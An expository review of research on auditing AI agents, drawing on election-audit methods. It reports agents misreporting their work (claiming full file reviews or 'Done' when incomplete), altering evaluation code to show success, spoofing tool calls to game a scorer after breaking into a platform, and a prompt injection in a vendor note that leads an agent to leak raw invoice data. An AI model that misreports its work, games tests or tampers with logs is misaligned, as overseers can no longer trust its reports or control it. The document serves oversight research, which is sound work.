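Approval prompts cover only some actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of 21 agent products. Some products ask about every command. Others ask only when an action would reach outside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and many let the user click "always allow" and never see that kind of request again. The prompt can be a bare "Allow this action?", the raw command, a line-by-line view of changes to a file, or an outline of a whole plan. Usually it is the raw command on a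 single line, which people without technical training mostly can't judge.

In Anthropic's guide, Claude's role can closely resemble a BMD's. To request that a command be run on the user's computer, Claude fills in one field with the command and another with a plain-language description, and the guide's sample code prints them one above the other. The computer runs only the command, so a command that deleted the user's photographs would do so even if its description were "Remove temporary files". A user who understands commands can compare the two on the spot, which most voters can't do with a barcode, but anyone else has to trust the description.

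Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, objects that users of many coding agents approve a summary that the agent itself writes. He borrows the digital-signature principle that what you see should be what you sign, and finds it harder to satisfy with agents for two reasons. First, the agent under suspicion is also the one describing the action. Second, the action may be an obscure command that a trustworthy program has to translate before a person can judge it, whereas a bank transfer is easy to understand once a screen displays it accurately.

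Kodathala and colleagues likewise distinguish approving a description from approving the call. Their model is the European rules for online payments, which require that the customer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code be tied to both so that changing either invalidates it. In the plumber example, software that the agent cannot reach would read the pending call and display "$40.00 to P-118". If something later changed the amount to 400000, the approval would no longer be valid.

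That would fix the worst fault in the table, but two gaps remain even when the display is accurate. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that a call's effect can change between approval and execution. For instance, an email to a mailing list goes to whoever is on the list when the agent sends it, and someone may have joined since the user approved the email.

The other gap is that a prompt shows one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Earlier in the task, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the user would have to remember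 how the file was made to see the problem. Participants in the paper's experiment approved about a third of such unsafe requests even with a full log of earlier steps on the screen.

A ballot has no real counterpart to this, because each selection on it means the same thing whatever the voter selected before.

So the approving user can confirm what was requested but not what followed. Someone who approved $40 for the plumber could not see the false "paid" or the repeated payment. Unlike voters, though, users face no secrecy rule that stops them from saving a copy of what they asked for and approved, so they could back up a complaint with evidence. BMD voters can't do this, which is much of the reason Appel and colleagues call those machines not contestable. Users can also phone the plumber to check what was paid.

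### When a log can serve as ground truth

Researchers who test agents largely treat the log as a record of what happened. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. They argue that benchmark scores show only what an agent achieved, and that only logs show how and why. The faulty customer-service tasks illustrate this. They come from a benchmark that simulates an airline's customers and database, for which the researchers had results from 13 models. When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks a model could be expected to complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The scores alone would have made the models look about half as reliable as they were.

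Treating the log as ground truth seems reasonable in that setting. The evaluators run the harness, and they are testing the model, which is separate from the software that writes the log. If they doubted an entry, they could check it against the simulated airline's database.

Kirgis and colleagues also separate a log's contents by whether the benchmark, the software around the model or the model itself produced them. They ask evaluators to confirm that the harness has not left out anything essential, such as instructions or outcomes. Their concern here is missing entries rather than false ones. They do not claim that log analysis is enough by itself. One problem they list is that agents have altered evaluation code so that it reported success, which means agents can sometimes change a test's own software.

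A company that deploys an agent usually runs the harness too, so a customer who complains may suspect the company's software as much as the model. Figuera objects that whoever acts also writes the record of the action, and that the code that misbehaves may be the code that writes the log. This objection is too strong for a simple mistake by the model. Picking the wrong amount gives the model no control over the log, so the harness will still record that amount accurately. The objection has much more force when the harness is faulty or the operator has something to hide. If the model had entered 400000 for the plumber's payment, the log would show it. But the conversion step changed the amount after the harness had written its entry, so the log showed 4000 and the customer lost $4,000.

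## How often agents' reports disagree with their own records

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. Researchers who compared these agents' reports with their records found mismatches in anything from 1.7% of cases to more than half, depending mainly on how demanding the work was and what they counted as a mismatch.

### Reports on real work

The most direct measurement comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session where they could, and kept 435 that described the agent's own work. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful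 claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Sixty-two of these reports had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they could support. In one session, an agent tested a plugin against a mock client rather than the actual services, then assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it.

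When the records could not settle a claim, Yang and colleagues left it unresolved but kept the report in the total of 435. A report whose only doubtful claim was unresolved therefore counts among the 273 with no identified problem, so the true share of reports with a problem in the sample may be higher than 37%. In a separate collection of 395 disputed claims, the records had too little information to settle 56, or about one in seven. Unreadable ballots were far rarer than that in Georgia's image audit.

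The 37% applies only to this sample, and the rate for coding agents in general could differ. The developers had agreed to publish their logs and worked in public repositories, and sessions they abandoned may have left no logs.

The collection of disputed claims contains only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of the 339 claims that the records could settle, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported a number, an action or a test result, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work to the wrong file, version or source. Some claims fell into two groups. Users don't challenge claims they believe, so these shares lean towards errors that users can notice.

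Many of the overstated reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done." An auditor who only confirmed that each action in the report appeared in the log would have found nothing wrong. An auditor can check "Betsy Brown" against 091511 with one lookup, but to check "Done" they must know what the user asked for and decide whether the recorded actions achieved it.

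Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to make this judgement. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a report and the log that precedes it, list the claims it can check, and label each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, giving both equal weight. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of claims given a label that were labelled correctly) and recall (the share of claims that should have that label that received it).

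FaithDetector's result on unfaithful claims, the ones that matter most, is weaker than its average. The published percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in this test, about one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector flagged 421 of them, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. The same model did much worse when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, with 289 correct flags and 78 false alarms. But the test left out unresolved claims, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector.

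Some of the alarms counted as false are debatable. In one log, a file was missing, an installation command ran successfully, and the agent reported that the command had created the file. The annotators accepted the report because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because the log contained no later check for the file.

### Claims to have read every file

Two months earlier, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had asked whether agents that claim to have read a set of files had opened them all, a narrower question that software could mostly answer. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a 100-file billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, leaving 1,140 runs.

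Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, even under a lenient standard that counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool call. Lack of space cannot explain the unread files for the eight proprietary models, because every set of files fit in their context windows.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged each incomplete run using the agent's final report and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. Smyth and colleagues called a report misleading if it falsely claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Reports were misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs, and the rate for individual models ranged from 59% to 96%.

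| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82.5% |
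| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96.2% |

In the most blatant case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them.

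The second example is a mismatch only if omissions count. It seems fair to count them here, because the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review. But this choice changes the mismatch rate a lot for some models. If only false statements count, the rate for Grok-4.6 falls from 75.6% to 9.8%, and the overall rate from 80.4% to 52.8%.

To test the judge, Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each of the 774 incomplete runs. All eight agreed on 91.1% of the runs. This shows the judge was consistent, but it could still have been biased in the same direction each time.

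The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and the files interconnected, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers had a warning.

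The choice of denominator reversed the result of a second experiment. The researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring half the runs to hand parts of the work to subagents (helper agents) and forbidding it in the other half. Of the incomplete reviews, 93.8% were misleading with subagents, compared with 80.7% without them. But there were fewer incomplete reviews with subagents (195, compared with 342), so the same number of runs produced fewer misleading reports (183, compared with 276).

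### Pull requests that describe the wrong change

A pull request is a code change submitted for review with a title and a description. Reviewers can compare the description with the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. In January 2026, Gong, Pinna and colleagues used a program to compare the two for 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026). They rated 406 of them, or 1.7%, as highly inconsistent.

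This figure is far below 37%, partly because the measure is much coarser. It combines three checks: whether the description's length fits the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentions are among those changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. Two authors labelled 600 pull requests by hand to set the cut-off, and they counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned.

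In the hand-labelled set, the measure found only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of its flags were right. If those rates held for the full collection, there would be about 550 clear mismatches, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 hand-labelled cases were not a simple random sample. A diff also can't show whether a fix works or whether the agent ran the tests it mentions, so this comparison misses many of the overstated successes that Yang and colleagues found.

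The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or clearly mismatched pull requests by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. The description understated the change in another 22.0% and had placeholder or generic text in 18.8%.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. An abandoned or half-finished pull request may have a poor description and also deserve rejection, so this difference does not establish that reviewers catch bad descriptions. Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent, but not for whether the work was finished.

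### Why similar wording does not establish accuracy

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) report a more reassuring result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. They examined 24,014 merged pull requests by agents. On one measure, the average similarity between descriptions and diffs was 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for pull requests by people. They conclude that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with the code.

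The 0.94 is a similarity score from CodeBERT, a model that turns a piece of text or code into a long list of numbers. The score measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, and texts about the same subject usually score high. "The timeout is now 30 seconds" and "The timeout is now 300 seconds" would probably score close to 1 because they share a subject and nearly all their words, though they cannot both be true. A similarity score would therefore be a poor way to tell apart two statements that differ only in a number.

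A CodeBERT score of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 24,014 pull requests scored below 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge do not report scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, which would be a useful comparison. On a measure based on shared words, agents averaged only 0.12. The study also covered only merged pull requests, which excluded many of the worst mismatches, since maintainers rejected most of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged.

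Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model of this kind as a detector. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled set were right.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared descriptions with commit messages, the short notes saved with each step of the work. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But an agent typically writes both the description and the messages, so a high score may mean only that it gave the same account twice, like a ballot-marking device that prints Ames in both the text and the code. Pham and Ghaleb warn that similarity scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

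### Complaints are not a base rate

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. The researchers used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of such failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of the descriptions (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented its own actions, for example by reporting that it had updated a file when it had not.

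The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false. People seldom post about a task that went well, and a false report produces no complaint if nobody notices it. Smyth and colleagues cite a similar figure from Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes, not of the 20,574 coding sessions in which they occurred.

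A survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is, though the researchers did not intend to use them that way. They described failures from the taxonomy to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The failures that users recalled without prompting were no better a guide. Of the 16 people asked whether they had seen agents flatter or apologize excessively, 13 had, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure they had experienced.

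Participants also tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, and misreported actions were among the failures they considered serious and hard to notice. One participant said they had started reviewing the diff before saving any changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### Whether people check

That habit may be unusual, and checking does not always work. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people eight web tasks that an agent had already attempted, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent's answer was wrong on half the tasks. Participants had up to five minutes to accept or correct each answer.

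For half of the tasks, they used HANSEL, a program in which a model picks out the web pages the agent relied on. HANSEL opens these pages live, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the relevant parts highlighted. For the other half, they had the agent's answer and ordinary links to its sources. Both versions included a step-by-step log.

When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 trials (67.9%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Even with HANSEL, about a third of the agent's wrong answers led to wrong submissions, although participants knew that a researcher was watching and that their job was to submit a correct answer. People in Houston who compared a printed ballot with their own list missed far fewer errors, but their list already contained the right answers.

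With HANSEL, participants took 130 seconds on average to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 without it. They also felt more confident, at 6.05 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.82, which is a little worrying without a clear gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted the answer without examining whether those steps were right.

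According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check the prompts. Anthropic notes that most are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

A better test is to include dangerous commands on purpose and count how many of them people block. The software vendor Hyrax gives second-hand results from such a test on its blog. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a reason to publicise these figures, since it was replacing the prompts with the classifier by default.

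Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People may read a plan more carefully than the twentieth command in a row, but they can also reject a plan because they want a different one.

Smaller studies suggest why people approve so much:

- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.
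- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but permits whatever the script contains.
- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

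The last result could mean that reviewers became less careful, but the code may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned which agents to trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly notes that people may repeatedly approve prompts out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

None of these studies measured how often ordinary users open a log to check a finished report. Approval rates are at best an indirect guide, because users have to respond when a prompt interrupts them but open a log only if they choose to.

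### The log as the answer key

The studies by Yang and Smyth show that agents' reports often include claims their logs don't support, at least for coding work and long file reviews. Both studies assume the log is correct and check the report against it, the reverse of a ballot audit. That is reasonable for testing reports, but neither study measures how often the logs are wrong or incomplete. Gong and colleagues use diffs, which are a more reliable reference because a diff is the proposed change itself rather than an account of it, but diffs cover only the code.

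A study that compared reports with logs would give the right result for only one of the five faults in the plumber's payment, the summary that gave cents as dollars. It would count three wrong reports as faithful and one true report as false.

The same problem could affect Smyth and colleagues' results. If the software that captured the transcripts lost the output of a file-reading command, an agent that truthfully reported reading the file would have looked dishonest. There is no sign that this happened often, and the researchers captured the transcripts themselves, but the accuracy of their rates depends on it not happening.

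Agents can also falsify the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with tampering. METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. This was one unusual incident, so 7% is not a general error rate for agent logs. But if one of those agents had reported a spoofed call as real, its report would probably have matched its transcript.

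## What a random sample of agent records can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues compared 435 agent reports with their logs by hand. A company whose agents produce a million tool-call records a month couldn't check them all that way and would have to take a sample. Election auditors often need to check only about a hundred ballots. A sample that small can show whether mismatches in an agent's log are common, but it will probably miss a rare one, and the company may be worried about just a single deletion or payment.

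### Why a small sample of ballots is enough

Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* gives an example in which Alice beats Bob 10,000 votes to 9,000, with 20,000 ballot cards cast. At least 500 cards, or 2.5%, would have to be false in Alice's favour for the reported winner to be wrong, so a sample of about 125 cards is enough for a 5% risk limit.

If only one of the 20,000 cards is false, those 125 draws have about a 0.6% chance of including it. That low chance doesn't matter, because one card can't change the winner.

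An agent's log has no equivalent of an election's margin of victory. If an agent deletes a customer's database once in a million actions, the other 999,999 actions don't make up for the deletion. The length of the log also matters, unlike the size of an electorate. If the log doubles in length and still contains only one deletion, a random sample of the same size is half as likely to include it.

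### How many records an auditor has to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is bad, meaning that each has the fault the auditor is looking for, such as a summary that contradicts it. One random draw turns up a good record with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws turn up nothing but good records with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one bad record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

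This is the same formula as for live tests of BMDs. For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, so *n* must be about 3/*p*.

| Share of bad records | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | If the reviewer misses half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 599,145 |

A small team could read the number of records in the first row in a day, but the number in the last row is too large for people to read by hand. If 3,000 random records are all good, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are bad, but a log of a million records could still contain nearly 1,000 bad ones.

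The table assumes that the log is much longer than the sample. For shorter logs, Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a simple estimate of the sample needed to find at least one of *b* bad objects among *N* with 95% confidence, if the auditor never checks the same object twice:

*N*(1 − e^(−3/*b*))

With ten bad records in a million, this comes to about 259,000, less than the table's 300,000. With one bad record, it comes to 95% of the log. Sampling saves almost no work here, because any record an auditor skips could be the bad one. A sample of 10,000 from that log would already be a large project, and it would have a 1% chance of including the bad record.

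### Reviewers who miss faults

The middle column of the table applies only if the reviewer recognises every bad record they see. If the reviewer misses half of them, each draw exposes a fault with probability *p*/2 instead of *p*, so the required sample roughly doubles. That miss rate is realistic, since the program that Gong and colleagues ran on pull requests missed nearly half of the clear mismatches in their hand-labelled set.

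If only one of a million records is bad, a reviewer who misses half the faults has a 50% chance of catching it even after reading them all, so a larger sample can't make up for a weak reviewer. Financial auditors call this nonsampling risk. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, warns that auditors may overlook errors in documents they examine, so a procedure can fail even if it covers every item.

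Measuring how many faults a reviewer misses is also hard, because it requires many known faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this for a program that scans agents' transcripts for violations. The researchers expected random sampling to turn up too few violations, so for each benchmark they aimed to have people review 25 transcripts that the program had flagged and 25 that it had not. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many the program caught had wide margins of error.

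Some faults don't appear in any single record. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice-row example, a reviewer who saw only the copying or only the sending would probably pass it. Drawing whole tasks instead of single records solves this, but each draw then takes much longer to read.

### Records that never reach the sample

A larger sample would not help in two of the plumber examples. In one, a conversion step changed the amount after logging, so the log and the agent's report agreed on $40 while the plumber received $4,000. Even if that fault affected every payment, an auditor could compare every log entry with its report and find no mismatch. In the other, the network code sent a payment twice, and the second payment had no log entry to sample.

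The PCAOB's standard states that financial auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones and should instead sample from a source that includes the omissions. To look for sales missing from the books, for example, they can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment has a recorded sale.

Protecting the log against tampering doesn't reveal what was never logged. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain, but failing to write an entry doesn't. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

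*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes separate measures for two ways a log can fall short. Action Coverage Rate is the share of important actions that appear in the log. Record Fidelity measures whether the entries keep enough detail to reconstruct what happened. An auditor can judge fidelity from a sample of entries, but measuring coverage requires a count of all important actions, including unlogged ones, and that count can't come from the log.

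In an election, the ballot manifest lists how many ballots there are, and officials can check that total against the number of voters who signed in. AI agents have no sign-in sheet, so the nearest equivalent would be a count kept by whoever received the agent's calls, such as a bank or hotel.

A simpler option is a counter at a gateway between the agent and outside services. If the gateway numbers every call, a log that jumps from 41 to 43 is missing a record. However, records missing from the end of the log leave no gap, and a call that goes around the gateway gets no number. If the harness assigns the numbers itself, the counter is no more independent than a ballot manifest copied from the scanner.

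Without a reliable counter, auditors may still be able to estimate how many actions are missing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose an agent's logs contain 300 actions, and a later inspection of the files and database finds traces of 190 actions, 10 of which are not in the logs. The inspection therefore found 180 of the 300 logged actions, or 60%. If it also found 60% of the unlogged actions, there were about 17 of them in total, and about seven appear in neither the logs nor the inspection's findings.

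Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the software that carried the log data for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from every record. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because the test laptop had slowed down or gone to sleep. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, which is too few to show that the method met its target of 90%. Without inspection of the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both logs.

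The method can also fail with no warning in its output. Theodoro simulated logs that were 1.2 times as likely to lose a record if the inspection couldn't detect the action, and the share of intervals containing the true number fell to 18.7%. In another test, the agent performed 86% of its actions through scripts that could each run many operations but were logged as a single call, and the share fell to 75.9%. Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on the estimate, including exact matching of records between logs and at least two logs that itemise every route an action can take. Auditors have to check these conditions by examining how the system was built.

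Even a good estimate can't identify which records are missing. The intervals in the main test were typically 32 actions wide, so they could show that a log had lost many records but not whether a particular payment was among them. The test also didn't include anyone who was trying to hide anything.

### Fixing the records before the draw

An agent's operator should commit to the records before anyone draws the sample, as with Colorado's ballots, so that nobody can alter only the selected ones.

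*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that draws a verifiable random sample online in a few seconds. It is mainly meant for private AI benchmarks, but it works on any set of files. The owner of the data hashes each item together with a secret random value, so that nobody can guess the contents, and sends the signed list of hashes to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon produces the number that selects the sample. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds. The owner then reveals only the selected items, and anyone can check that they match the hashes and that the number selected them.

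Agent logs often contain customers' data, so sampling has a privacy advantage. An operator could commit to a million records and show an auditor only 3,000.

An owner could still cheat by submitting several lists of the same data in different orders and showing only the one whose sample contains the fewest bad items. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 100. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the owner escapes detection 35% of the time with one list and 88% of the time with the best of five. They therefore have the parties agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the auditor checks directly with the servers what they registered.

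The commitment prevents only changes made after it. An operator who commits once a month has up to a month to alter the log first, so committing every few minutes would be much safer. If the harness wrote a false entry, the hash preserves it. Karamuk and colleagues say that sampling the committed items can't show that nothing was left out, and compare this with the separate compliance audit in elections.

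### Checking more where more is at stake

Election auditors can give every ballot the same chance of being drawn because all ballots count equally, but some tool calls matter more than others. In financial audits, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample only from the rest.

Suppose a log of a million records contains 2,000 payments and deletions and 998,000 file reads and web searches. An auditor could check all 2,000 payments and deletions and a random 3,000 of the other records. A reviewer would then be certain to see a single bad payment, whereas a uniform random sample of 5,000 records would have a 0.5% chance of including it. The 3,000 random records would still give the auditor a 95% chance of finding a fault that affected 1 in 1,000 of the routine records. Splitting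 the check this way seems to be the most useful change an auditor could make to the ballot method.

It is hard to decide which records are routine. A call to a payment tool is easy to recognise, but a command that runs a script could do almost anything. If agents run most of their actions through scripts, as in Theodoro's test, an auditor has to either treat the scripts as high-stakes or open them and list what they did.

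Auditors can also give some records a higher chance of selection than others. In elections, this matters when auditors draw whole precincts. Aslam, Popa and Rivest warn in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* that methods designed for equal precincts can be inefficient or lose statistical confidence when the sizes differ. For payments, an auditor could make the chance of selection proportional to the amount, so that *p* in the formula becomes a share of the money instead of a share of the records. If bad payments make up 1% of the money, 299 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if only a handful of a million payments are bad.

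Weighting the sample by dollar amount also brings back something like a margin. Financial auditors set a tolerable misstatement, the largest error that wouldn't make the accounts seriously wrong. If a company reports that its agents issued $1 million in refunds, and an error of up to $50,000 would be acceptable, the auditor is looking for faults that affect 5% of the money, so a small sample will do. But the amounts used as weights come from the log. If the log shows $40 for a payment that was actually $4,000, that payment has a hundredth of the chance of being sampled that it should have.

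Another approach is to look first at records that seem unusual. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a program that compares groups of agents and picks out kinds of action that are more common in one group than in the others. In one set of tests, the behaviour the researchers were looking for made up 1.1% of actions. A person following the program's list reached it at the fourth action, compared with the 91st in random order. That is a great improvement for finding faults, but an auditor who follows the list and finds nothing can't use the detection formula to say how rare faults are, because the formula only works with random draws whose chances are known. A sensible audit would probably use both the list and a random sample, and keep their results separate.

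### Stopping early and changing direction

Auditors rarely want to fix the whole sample in advance. They check some records, look at the results and decide whether to continue. This is a mistake with ordinary statistical tests, because an auditor who retests after every record until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result, even if nothing is wrong. Risk-limiting audits (RLAs) avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets, which also lets auditors change what they check next.

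*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) applies this to tests of AI systems. It defines a failure mode as a group that contains at least 5% of all cases and on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. With each case, the auditor bets that a group they have picked is a failure mode, and they can switch groups at any time. If the system has no failure mode, the auditor's chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, as in an RLA, no matter how they choose the cases.

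Zhou and colleagues tested a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The threshold was 83%. Suppose an auditor bets on that worst category and guesses its accuracy correctly. Under the simplest of the paper's betting rules, each wrong answer from the program multiplies the auditor's money by about 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.7. The auditor reaches $20 after about 20 cases on average. Most auditors don't know the worst category beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues built an automatic auditor that learned from earlier answers where to look, and it came to concentrate on the weak categories.

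The auditor uses a second, opposite bet to test whether the system has passed. This bet gains money when the cases the auditor picks turn out well. It can start only after a number of cases that the auditor sets in advance, because before then no valid test can do better than its own false-alarm rate, as Zhou and colleagues prove.

A pass shows only that this auditor's search method did not find a failure mode. In the experiments, auditors with poor search methods often passed systems that had one, and Zhou and colleagues warn against treating a pass from a weak auditor as proof that the system is reliable. Their 5% minimum also excludes rare events. A summary that is wrong for a whole category of tasks could count as a failure mode, but a single false record of a deletion could not.

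### Auditing a benchmark winner

The mathematics of ballot audits applies almost directly to choosing the best of several agents on a benchmark. Each agent attempts the same tasks, and the agent with the most passes wins. Tests, not the agents' own reports, determine whether each attempt passes. The comparison has an outcome and a margin, as an election does, and anyone who doubts a result can run the attempt in full.

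Running every agent on every task is expensive. *GateAudit* (Panda, December 2026) uses risk-limiting audit (RLA) methods to find the winner with fewer complete runs and at most a 5% chance of naming the wrong agent. Each agent first gets a limited number of steps on each task, such as 40. An attempt that finishes within the limit would have the same result in a full run if the software behaves identically each time. Unfinished attempts initially count as failures, which gives a provisional leader, much as a machine count does in an election. The audit then completes randomly chosen unfinished attempts and uses the results to bet against each rival being the true winner. A rival can overtake the leader only if the corrections add up to at least the leader's margin.

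In random groups of agents, the provisional leader was the wrong agent in at least seven groups out of ten. Panda's main version therefore allots four percentage points of the 5% risk to testing the provisional leader and the remaining one to a second round of draws among the agents still in contention.

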